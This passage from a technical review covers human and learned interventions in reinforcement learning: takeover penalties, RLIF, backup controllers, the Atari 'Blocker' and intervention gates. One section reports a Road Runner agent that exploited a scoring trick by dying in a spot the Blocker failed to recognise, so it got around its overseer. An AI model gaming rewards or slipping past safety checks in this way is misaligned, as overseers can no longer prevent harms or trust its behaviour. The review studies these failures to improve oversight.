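*CaRL* (2025) notes that early driving agents with this kind of simple reward, speed plus termination, succeeded only where there was no other traffic. *CaRL* rewards its simulated car only for progress along the route and ends the episode after a collision or other major infraction. While the car breaks a lesser rule, such as a speed limit, the simulator multiplies its reward by a reduction factor. The reward therefore never falls below zero, as it could if a penalty were subtracted, so the car has no losses to escape by crashing. With 1,024 samples per update instead of 256, the simple reward worked much better and outperformed a more elaborate reward that combined many terms.

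*CaT* (2024) uses a milder form of termination for a four-legged robot. When the robot violates a constraint, the episode ends only with some probability. If the expected reward from continuing is 100, a 5% chance of ending the episode reduces it by 5. The designer can therefore make the punishment proportionate by adjusting the probability, without adding a separate penalty.

Recent work on human takeovers in driving focuses more on what the recordings contain. *DRARL* (2025) reconstructs the seconds before a disengagement and looks for movements of nearby road users that might explain it. If it finds none, it discards the case as a casual disengagement, which automates part of what the "undo" command did. Otherwise, the agent practises in the reconstructed scene. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines DAgger with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better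 of two behaviours. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) first fine-tunes a driving model on takeover recordings, then applies reinforcement learning in simulated versions of the same situations, where further mistakes are harmless. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) also trains on takeovers, and treats the human driving in them as imperfect.

### Emergency stops that shrink the task

Three theoretical papers prove guarantees for agents whose episodes can end in a takeover. All three assume a task reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so ending an episode early never increases the agent's total task reward. RLIF trains without a task reward and needs a different kind of guarantee.

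In Ainsworth and colleagues' scheme, a human supervisor or an automatic trigger ends the episode whenever the agent leaves an allowed set of states. This speeds up learning because the agent has fewer states to explore, but the best policy might need to visit a state outside the set.

If the set includes every state that an expert ever visits, the policy that scores best with stops does at least as well as the expert, even after the stops are removed. The expert never triggers a stop, so its score is the same with or without them, and the best policy with stops must at least match it. Removing the stops can't lower that policy's score, because no reward is negative. If some rewards were negative, a stop could raise a policy's score, and the argument would fail.

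Now let the set leave out some states that the expert occasionally visits. Add up the probabilities that the expert visits each of them during an episode, and call the total ξ. If an episode lasts at most H steps, then

expert's score − score of the best policy under the stops ≤ ξH

For ξ = 0.02 and H = 100, the expert would trigger a stop in at most 2% of episodes and lose at most 100 points each time, so the gap is at most 2 points out of a possible 100. The bound applies to the best policy available under the stops, which a learning algorithm still has to find.

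The trigger can also be learned from recordings of the expert's states, without the actions. In that case the gap is at most (ξ + ε)H with a probability of at least

1 − |S| × exp(−2ε²n / |S|²)

where |S| is the number of states, n is the number of recordings, and ε allows for errors in estimating how often the expert visits each state. This guarantee is extremely cautious. For a grid of 64 squares, an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it requires about 5.9 million recordings. In an experiment on a slippery grid with holes, Ainsworth and colleagues got very good results from as few as ten.

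When stops replaced the half of the states in the same grid that the best policy was least likely to visit, the agent learned much faster and its final performance hardly suffered. Stops also ruled out bad habits in a simulated running robot. Without them, many policies flipped the robot over and scooted along instead of running.

This kind of stop isn't triggered by an agent that stays where it started, because the expert was there too, so the task reward has to get the agent moving. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a different set of allowed states for each time step, so that staying at the start would soon trigger a stop.

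### An observer whose patience runs out

A passenger may tolerate one sharp turn but end the ride after several. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with an observer who assigns a cost to each action in each state. The agent never sees these costs. If they add up to C so far, the observer ends the episode at the current step with probability

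ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

where b sets how patient the observer is. For b = 5, the probability is 0.7% when C is 0, 12% when C is 3, and 50% when C is 5. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

Being stopped carries no penalty except the loss of later reward. The chance of surviving each step, 1 − ρ, acts as a discount factor. Suppose each step earns 1, the agent causes no further costs, and the ride could go on indefinitely. Continuing is then worth 1/ρ, which is about 149 when the accumulated cost C is 0 but only 8.4 when C is 3. Most of the future reward is therefore lost before the passenger has intervened. To act well, the agent has to track C as well as the current state.

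The agent can learn the costs because every step without a stop is also evidence. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in the same state at the same point in the episode. Their bound on the regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy, grows roughly as √K over K episodes, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero. Running four times as many episodes roughly halves the bound on the average loss.

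The bound holds with high probability, but only if the observer follows the assumed formula. It is also loose. Doubling the maximum episode length makes it about 19 times larger, and it grows further when the observer almost never or almost always stops the agent, because the costs are then hard to estimate. The regret measures the agent's performance only while the observer can still stop it.

For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues built a version with neural networks and tested it in a driving game that gave rewards for overtaking. In one test, a simulated passenger was programmed to dislike the car collecting coins. In another, five people watched recorded drives and marked where they would have stopped them, and a model trained on their 512 stops simulated the passenger. The scores are average task rewards over five training runs.

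| Training method | Simulated passenger | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores stops | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs and survival discount | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Same, plus a penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The method's advantage with the simulated passenger is unsurprising, because that passenger followed the formula the method assumes. With the model of human passengers, a fixed penalty did almost as well as the basic method, and the difference (7.4 versus 8.3) is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding a penalty for the estimated costs helped in one test and hurt in the other, so even a well-estimated penalty needs tuning.

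### A backup controller that steps in

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) replaces the human supervisor with a rule and a backup controller. The backup takes over if the estimated risk of the agent's proposed action exceeds the risk of letting the backup act by more than a threshold η. With η at 0.05, an action with a risk of 0.08 triggers a takeover if the backup's risk is 0.02. If both risks are 0.60, the agent stays in control because the backup would be no safer.

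The backup steers the real system to safety, but the agent's training record ends with its own rejected action and a reward of −1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from these records. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds on the resulting policy when it acts without the backup:

lost reward ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + e

risk ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + e

Lost reward is relative to a comparison policy, which can be any policy, such as the best safe one. P is the probability that the comparison policy would have triggered a takeover. The term e is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible score in the modified training problem, and σ allows for error in the risk estimates. Risk is the probability of entering an unsafe state, with later failures discounted.

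With a discount factor of 0.99, P = 0.01 and e = 0.01, the lost reward is at most 2.01 out of a possible 100. If the backup's estimated risk is 1%, σ is 0 and η is 0.0002, the learned policy's risk is at most 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04, or 4%. But with η = 0.05, the middle term alone is 5, which makes the limit useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An e of 1 also makes the limit useless, even though it is only 1% of the maximum reward. The safety guarantee therefore requires a very low threshold (η) and nearly perfect learning (a small e).

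A larger penalty can help with the second requirement. The risk bound includes e divided by the size of the penalty, so with a penalty of 100 instead of 1, an e of 1 adds only 0.01 to the risk. The bound on lost reward stays at 2P / (1 − γ) + e, because the version with a penalty of 1 is loose enough to cover the larger penalty. But a larger penalty widens the range of possible scores, which can make it harder to keep e small.

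The proof also requires at least one acceptable action in every state where the backup might take over. Otherwise the agent may choose a route that ends in a takeover because the reward along the way outweighs the penalty. If a route earns 1 point per step for 20 steps and then reaches a state where every action triggers a takeover, its total discounted value is 18.2 − 0.8 = 17.4. An agent whose alternative is worth 0 will take that route. A human supervisor can easily create such states, as in the example of the car twenty metres from the truck.

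Wagener and colleagues saw what may be the same problem on a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. A simple rule predicted the height after the next action and called in the backup if that height fell outside a slightly narrower range. The robot never left the allowed range during training, but it was consistently unsafe once the backup was removed. They think this probably happened because the rule left the robot with no acceptable action in some states. When they trained the robot with a rule that predicted several steps ahead, it stayed safe without the backup.

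## Can a learned blocker prevent catastrophes during training?

Wagener and colleagues evaluated their agent after removing the backup controller. Saunders and colleagues kept their safeguard on permanently because they wanted an agent to learn a task without causing any catastrophes. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, such as hitting a pedestrian as opposed to driving too slowly.

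A penalty alone cannot prevent every catastrophe during training, because an agent that starts with no knowledge has to try a harmful action, or a similar one, before a penalty can steer it away. If a human blocks the action, the agent receives the penalty without causing the harm, but the human has to keep watching. An agent may need 100 million steps to learn a video game, too many for a person to watch, so Saunders and colleagues trained the Blocker to take over.

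### From a person to a classifier

They tested the scheme on three Atari games and chose a catastrophe for each. In Pong, the paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on Level 1, which usually happens when it touches the Coyote chasing it.

For about 4.5 hours, one researcher watched a slowed-down game frame by frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The software recorded each state, the agent's proposed action and whether the researcher blocked it. The team then paused the game and trained the Blocker, a neural network for images, to predict the researcher's decisions. When play resumed, the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The agent kept learning during this time, but the Blocker no longer changed.

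All three catastrophes are locally avoidable, which means a different action at the last moment still prevents them. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the games, and the Blocker needed only simple replacement actions. In Pong, it replaced every blocked action with moving the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent chose again until the Blocker allowed its action, and the Blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous.

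The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose four actions score 0.01, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90, and the last two are catastrophic. A threshold of 0.5 lets one catastrophe through, 0.25 blocks only the two catastrophes, and 0.1 also blocks a harmless action. Saunders and colleagues chose thresholds low enough to avoid missed catastrophes and accepted some false alarms. They suggest starting very low and raising the threshold until the agent can learn the task. A threshold that stays too low slows the agent down and also penalises a harmless action with each false alarm.

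### Two successes and a partial failure

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At that rate, a million frames would still contain about 100 deaths.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. It kept deaths rare for most of the training run, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent was exploiting a known scoring trick. Points are easier to collect on Level 1 than on Level 2, so an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment and replaying some of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual version of the trick, but the agent found another. It ran along the very top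 of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote. This position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is probably why the Blocker missed it.

The agent found this gap through random exploration and needed no knowledge of the Blocker. It came across various ways of dying, the Blocker stopped and penalised those it detected, and extra points reinforced the one it missed. The penalty gave no extra protection, because the same classifier triggered both the penalty and the block.

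Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected data cut the average death rate 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Mistakes in the human labels had therefore caused much of the problem, and correcting them took far less time than collecting the labels.

The Pong Blocker was much more robust. It worked without further training on agents with different network designs and on one with a different learning algorithm. It even worked on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt, and all the agents still mastered the game. So an agent that seeks out catastrophes can defeat a Blocker only if it finds a route to one that the Blocker fails to recognise, and Pong offers far fewer of these routes than Road Runner.

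### Why the penalty alone was not enough

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked after the initial period of human oversight. The penalty exceeded the best score the agent could achieve by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty and made the test less fair.

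The penalty greatly reduced catastrophes compared with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. The blocked agents also improved faster and reached higher scores.

To find out why catastrophes persisted, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent still proposed a catastrophic action. They tested it with and without further learning. They also compared picking actions at random with probabilities set by its policy, as the agent normally does, with always picking the most probable action.

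| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Picks actions at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always picks the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice while the agent was still learning made the attempts more frequent, from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13 (0.079 per episode), which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts with or without random choice. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. The rate may have risen because an agent without random choice repeats a mistake every time until an update corrects it.

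After the normal agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent frozen when this probability was high could do much worse than the zero in the table.

Blocking did not stop the agent from forgetting either. The agent in the table was supervised by the Blocker and penalized for each attempt, yet it kept trying. The Blocker made these attempts harmless and could do so indefinitely, because it was no longer learning and so could not forget.

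### Catastrophic forgetting

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this cycle. An agent that stores a separate value for each state keeps the old value of a dangerous state until it returns there. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so each update for a familiar state can also change its estimates for states the agent no longer visits. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it make up a shrinking share of the training data. If the replay buffer holds the last million transitions and the last catastrophe happened two million transitions ago, the buffer no longer contains any examples. A larger penalty does not help, because it disappears from the buffer along with the catastrophe.

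Their remedy keeps the penalty and does without blocking. They train a second network to predict the probability F(s′) that the next state s′ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. This network has its own permanent store of dangerous states, and half of each batch of its training examples comes from that store. The agent's learning target becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 2 and the predicted risk is 0.3, the target falls by 0.6. The agent gets this reminder every time it approaches danger, even if its last catastrophe was long ago.

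Lipton and colleagues prove that the extra penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, and the predictions are accurate. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. In simple test environments, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. However, the method cannot prevent the first catastrophes, because the second network has to learn from them. It also seems not to help when the window is so short that it covers only states where the catastrophe is already inevitable.

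Forgetting may also matter less in simple environments. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier study that Saunders and colleagues built on, compared two agents in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. One agent received a large penalty whenever its paddle broke a speed limit, while the other had such actions blocked. Both received the game's state directly instead of as images. After 400,000 actions, the penalised agent scored almost as well as the blocked one, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse because it broke the limit many times before learning to obey it.

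### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

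At first, the untrained agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone, which kept ρ low. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

The penalty therefore works against the Blocker's training, because the Blocker gets fewer examples when the agent learns to avoid catastrophes sooner. In Space Invaders, after the overseer had blocked some shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed at the left edge of the screen and never went near the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at all three. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

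Supervising Space Invaders then took about four hours in total, for 40,000 frames. In a 2018 summary, Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervising all 5 million frames of training would take 125 hours. Their figures appear to imply 500 hours, since 5 million is 125 times 40,000 and each 40,000 took four hours, unless the two totals count frames differently. By either estimate, the Blocker saved most of the work.

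Games with dangers in later stages would require much more human supervision. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders acknowledged that the Blocker might not be able to take over completely in many domains. If new situations arise late in training, either a person has to watch throughout or the system has to detect the new situation and call the person back.

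### Better data and earlier warnings

Collecting more useful examples is one way to reduce the labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used a controller that learns a model of what its actions will do. The controller tries out random sequences of actions in the model and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It gave the Blocker more varied examples than a conventional learning agent did.

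The test used a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. After 1,000 steps of human labelling, the new Blocker caught every unsafe action in a test set and classified 89% of all actions correctly. A Blocker trained on the conventional agent's behaviour caught 96% of unsafe actions and classified 78% of all actions correctly. Although the new Blocker missed no unsafe actions in the test set, the agent it supervised still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times for the same kind of agent without a Blocker.

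Preventing catastrophes is harder in new environments. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) found that a blocking classifier helped to reduce catastrophes in unfamiliar grid worlds, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a more complex platform game. In CoinRun, the uncertainty of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, still helped to predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead. A system could use that prediction to decide when to call a person.

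The system has to intervene earlier to prevent catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined an ensemble of Blockers with a learned model of the environment. Before each action, the system simulates several steps of the agent's current policy. If the Blockers predict a high enough probability of catastrophe at any step, a planner replaces the action immediately.

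They also replaced the fixed penalty with one that depends on the predicted probability of catastrophe, p:

penalty = c × p

The factor c is larger once p reaches a set boundary. If c is 1 below a boundary of 0.5 and 10 above it, a probability of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.4, while a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 6. The agent receives this penalty whether or not the system blocks its action, so it gets a warning before the system blocks anything. In five simulated control tasks, Xu and colleagues report fewer catastrophes and faster learning than with the earlier methods they tested. Their version of the 2017 scheme used the same Blocker and planner but lacked the graded penalty, the look-ahead and a bonus for safe exploration, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

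### A gate that calls for help

More recent learned interveners are designed mainly to save human effort, and most allow some failures. Many control a gate that determines when a person should take over. The person then acts for a few steps instead of replacing a single action.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a gate to estimate when a person would want to intervene. During training, the gate's target is −1 for the person's own actions and +1 for agent actions that differ too much from them. A high estimate triggers a request for help. As the agent's actions come to resemble the person's, the estimates fall and the requests become rarer. The agent learns by imitation and receives no takeover penalty. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger, an earlier uncertainty-based method, in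 the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency.

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) keeps the penalty from RLIF, giving the agent −1 before each takeover. When the gate calls for help, a person controls the agent for a fixed number of steps, usually four, then says whether the call was necessary and whether this stretch of control went better than the previous one. The gate learns from these answers. The agent's training data leaves out the steps under human control, so the agent cannot learn bad habits from a clumsy correction.

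This design makes the agent's reward depend on the quality of the gate. Xue and colleagues tested that dependence on three simulated walking and running robots, using trained policies of varying skill in place of people. They kept the −1 rule and changed only the gate. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Gate | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from feedback on its calls | 94.1 | 117.6 | 87.1 |
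| Imitates past intervention decisions | 90.3 | 6.2 | 77.0 |
| Calls when several policies disagree | 81.1 | 17.8 | 22.1 |

The gate that imitates past decisions works on the same principle as the 2017 Blocker. It did well on one robot, moderately well on another and very badly on the third. The same penalty can therefore produce an expert or a near-beginner, depending on when the gate applies it. When Xue and colleagues used a good gate but replaced the simple penalty with a more detailed reward learned from the supervisors' preferences, the average score fell on all three robots, and on Hopper it dropped below zero.

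They also recruited students to supervise a car in a driving simulator, with random control delays to make the task harder. RLIF required a student's attention for all 20,000 training steps, while the gate required it for 7,900. The car trained with the gate completed 40% of its test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF. On a five-point scale, the students rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 with the gate and 4.7 with RLIF.

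With the gate, the car still hit something or left the road during training, accumulating a safety cost of 51, compared with 63 under RLIF. In testing, its safety cost per drive was 5.8, compared with 3.9 for RLIF, but it also earned more reward per drive, so the ratio of cost to reward was about the same. Because the person takes over only when the gate signals, they cannot prevent an accident that the gate does not detect in advance.

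### Automatic help before human help

The newest systems try to solve most problems without calling a person at all. *UniIntervene* (2026) adds an automatic recovery policy to HIL-SERL. It looks for a robot that has stopped making progress, since this is a more common reason for human help than danger. A value model estimates progress V on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system expects it to rise by at least 0.005 per step. Over the last eight steps, it calculates

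R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − change in V i steps ago), for i = 0, 1, …, 7

R is 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.02, if V has stayed at 0.3 throughout, and negative if V has been rising by 0.01 per step. A network learns to predict R, and the published threshold amounts to starting recovery once the prediction reaches zero. The system then searches its memory for a similar situation in which a robot later made progress, and steers towards the state that robot reached. A person takes over only if the situation is unsafe or too unfamiliar.

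On five tasks with a real robot arm, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test episodes for each method, that difference could be due to chance. The paper's formal objective includes a penalty for each step in which a human intervenes, but the published training procedure does not subtract it from the robot's reward.

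The recovery policy stays fixed while the robot improves, so it can become a poor match for the robot's current abilities. *UniIntervene++* therefore trains a scheduler alongside the robot. The scheduler chooses between letting the robot act, steering it back towards a successful demonstration, and running a task-specific program that combines basic movements. Its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of automatic help and another that grows with the length of the chosen option. The robot's own reward is the same as in HIL-SERL, and this reward does not penalise the robot for needing help.

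A scheduler with a reliable helper could keep using it and never detect that the robot has improved. To prevent this, the system regularly makes the robot act alone for a while and lengthens these periods when the robot does well. On a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

The comparison also included AutoSERL, which uses a single demonstration to guide the robot and help it recover.

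| Average over five tasks | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| *UniIntervene* | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Human control almost disappeared, but the robot still received help in 56% of training steps, nearly all of it automatic. Much of this help depended on the task-specific program. When the researchers removed the program and kept the training time the same, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Some of the effort saved on supervising the robot may therefore have gone into preparing programs for it.

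The 0.8% figure also excludes the time people spend watching the robot. In *UniIntervene++*, a person can still override the robot in an emergency, and these takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the robot was most likely to enter unsafe states. The 7,900 steps that Xue and colleagues report include both monitoring and control, so the two figures measure different kinds of effort.

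## How well does an agent learn when takeovers are its only reward?

Most of the systems described so far combine the takeover penalty with something else, such as a task reward, imitation of the person's corrections, or a permanent safeguard. RLIF, which Luo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, uses none of these and trains the agent only to avoid takeovers.

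### The training loop

Training starts from a small set of recorded demonstrations. For the simulated tasks, Luo and colleagues took these from the "expert" sets in D4RL, a public collection of recordings for testing reinforcement learning algorithms. They used 50 recordings for Adroit Pen, in which a robot hand turns a pen to a target position, 50 for Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, and 10 for Walker2d, in which a two-legged robot walks. They set every reward in the recordings to zero, so the agent could see what the experts did but not how well they scored.

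Training then proceeds in rounds. The agent updates its policy using all the data collected so far, then acts for several episodes while a supervisor watches. The supervisor can take over for a few steps at a time, more than once per episode. The software labels the new transitions (−1 just before each takeover, 0 otherwise) and adds them all to the replay buffer. In simulation, training lasted 100 rounds of five episodes each.

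Luo and colleagues updated the agents with RLPD, a version of soft actor-critic that Ball and colleagues published in 2023. It works well with a mix of old recordings and new experience. It trains several value networks at once and can make many updates for each new step, which helps it learn more from scarce data. The Hopper agent made 15 updates per step, the Pen agent five and the Walker2d agent one. RLIF changes only the reward labels, so in principle it would also work with other off-policy algorithms.

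Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid, to avoid the errors that neural networks introduce. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner along a set route, and the hidden task reward was much lower off that route. After each round of five supervised episodes, the agent recalculated its values exactly. Within 20 rounds, it followed the best route from start to goal. Its values still differed from the true ones, because they measured takeover risk rather than task reward, but they led to the same actions along the route.

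### A supervisor with separate skill and judgement

The larger simulated tasks needed a supervisor who could watch hundreds of episodes, so Luo and colleagues programmed one whose skill and judgement could differ. At each step, it compares the agent's action with the one that the expert policy π_exp would take, and judges both by the Q-values of the reference policy π_ref:

P(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

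P(takeover) = 1 − β otherwise

Here δ is the tolerance and β is how reliably the supervisor follows its own judgement. Luo and colleagues set β to about 0.95. Suppose δ is 2 and the expert's action has a Q-value of 80. If the agent's action has a Q-value of 75, the supervisor takes over with 95% probability. If the agent's action has a Q-value of 79, the difference is within the tolerance and the probability is 5%.

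Even a flawless agent therefore faces a takeover about once in every 20 steps that it controls. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the episode, a 5% chance of a penalty at every step adds up to −5, and a 95% chance adds up to −95. The agent can improve its score only within that range.

In the experiments, Luo and colleagues found a relative threshold more effective. The supervisor takes over with probability β if

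α × Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s))

with α at about 0.97. The tolerance is then 3% of the Q-value of the expert's action, which is 2.4 if that value is 80 but only 0.3 if it is 10. The rule makes sense only for positive Q-values. If both actions were worth −10, the left-hand side would be −9.7, and the supervisor would object to an action exactly as good as the expert's.

Luo and colleagues concede that this model may not fully represent real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond more to stalled progress than to single bad actions.

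Here, "no task reward" means only that the agent never sees task rewards. They still affect when the simulated supervisor takes over, because it judges actions using π_ref's Q-values, which were trained on data that included task rewards.

### Results with good and bad experts

Luo and colleagues trained experts of different skill levels by varying the training data. They then ran RLIF with the supervisor described above and with one that took over at random. For comparison, they ran DAgger and HG-DAgger, which copy the corrections, with the same experts. In one version of these runs, the expert took over when its action differed from the agent's by more than a set amount. In another, it took over at random, for about 85% of all steps. Behavioural cloning, which uses no takeovers, has one score per task.

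Pen scores are success rates in per cent. On the other two tasks, a reference expert scores 100, and a well-trained agent can score higher.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 | 54 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 | 54 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 54 |
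| Walker2d | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 | 44 |
| Walker2d | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 | 44 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 | 44 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 | 65 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 | 65 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 | 65 |

The results are most striking with the worst experts. On Hopper, an expert that scored 15 trained an agent that scored 108, while HG-DAgger reached only 25 with the same expert. On Pen, an expert that succeeded 10% of the time trained an agent that succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 29% for HG-DAgger. The Pen supervisor also took over less often as the agent improved, as one would expect if it was responding to real mistakes.

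Luo and colleagues describe RLIF as two to three times better, on average, than the best DAgger variants, but the advantage in their table is somewhat smaller. Averaged over the three experts, RLIF scored 1.4 times as high as the best variant for each task on Pen, 1.5 times on Walker2d and 2.1 times on Hopper. With the best Walker2d expert, HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored slightly higher than RLIF (113 versus 109), although the difference is within the variation between runs.

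In the last column, behavioural cloning, which receives no corrections, averaged 54 over the three tasks, higher than any of the DAgger variants. The worst expert's corrections left HG-DAgger far behind cloning on every task, even though it began by training on skilled recordings. The same thing can happen with human supervisors. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, HG-DAgger was ahead of the reinforcement learning methods for the first ten minutes, but on a task that invited clumsy corrections its success rate later fell to 40%.

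RLIF therefore leads HG-DAgger partly because imitating a bad expert hurts HG-DAgger's performance. Cloning is a better baseline for the worst experts, and RLIF still did much better than cloning on Walker2d (103 versus 44) and Hopper (108 versus 65). On Pen, the difference between 64 and 54 is smaller than the variation between runs of either method.

The learning algorithm also mattered a great deal. Luo and colleagues tested IQL, an algorithm designed to learn from fixed recordings, with the same two kinds of takeover. With the supervisor that judged by Q-values, IQL averaged 43 on Pen, 38 on Walker2d and 27 on Hopper, compared with 78, 104 and 109 for RLIF. On Walker2d, IQL did better with random takeovers, averaging 50. IQL stays close to the behaviour in its data, so it may have benefited from the larger number of expert actions that random takeovers supplied.

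### Judgement matters more than skill

The supervisor in these tests made good judgments even when its own actions were poor. On Walker2d, its Q-values were trained on data from an expert that scored 110, whichever policy was in control. Luo and colleagues then repeated the Walker2d test with Q-values trained on data from weaker experts. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Expert's own score | Q-values from a 10% expert's data | From a 60% expert's data | From a 110% expert's data |
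|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 79 ± 50 | 86 ± 19 | 109 ± 5 |
| 40 | 39 ± 20 | 71 ± 22 | 100 ± 6 |
| 20 | 34 ± 10 | 67 ± 8 | 103 ± 2 |

(The middle expert is labelled 40 here, but its last result is identical to the one for the expert labelled 70 in the main comparison, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

With good Q-values, replacing the best expert with the worst lowered performance by only six points. With the worst expert, replacing good Q-values with bad ones lowered it by 69 points, leaving the agent below behavioural cloning. RLIF can therefore do without a supervisor who performs the task well, but it depends heavily on one who can tell good actions from bad. Xue and colleagues' comparison of gates also supported this conclusion.

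Luo and colleagues explain that inaccurate Q-values make the decision to intervene "uncalibrated". A badly calibrated supervisor can be worse than one that takes over at random. With the best expert, the agent scored 79 when the supervisor used the worst Q-values and 107 when takeovers were random. Random takeovers penalise good and bad actions equally often, whereas a supervisor with inaccurate Q-values penalises some good actions every time. However, scores varied by 50 points between runs, too much to be sure that the badly calibrated supervisor was worse, and the two supervisors probably also supplied different numbers of expert actions.

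In practice, these results make a person's ability to recognise good progress matter more than their ability to do the task. People can often recognise good progress, which is the argument for RLIF. But judging actions with Q-values from a 110% expert's data is very demanding. It requires detecting that an action will lower the total reward by a few per cent, possibly many steps later, before the action has any visible effect. Few human supervisors could do that for the leg joints of a walking robot.

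### How a bad expert trained a good agent

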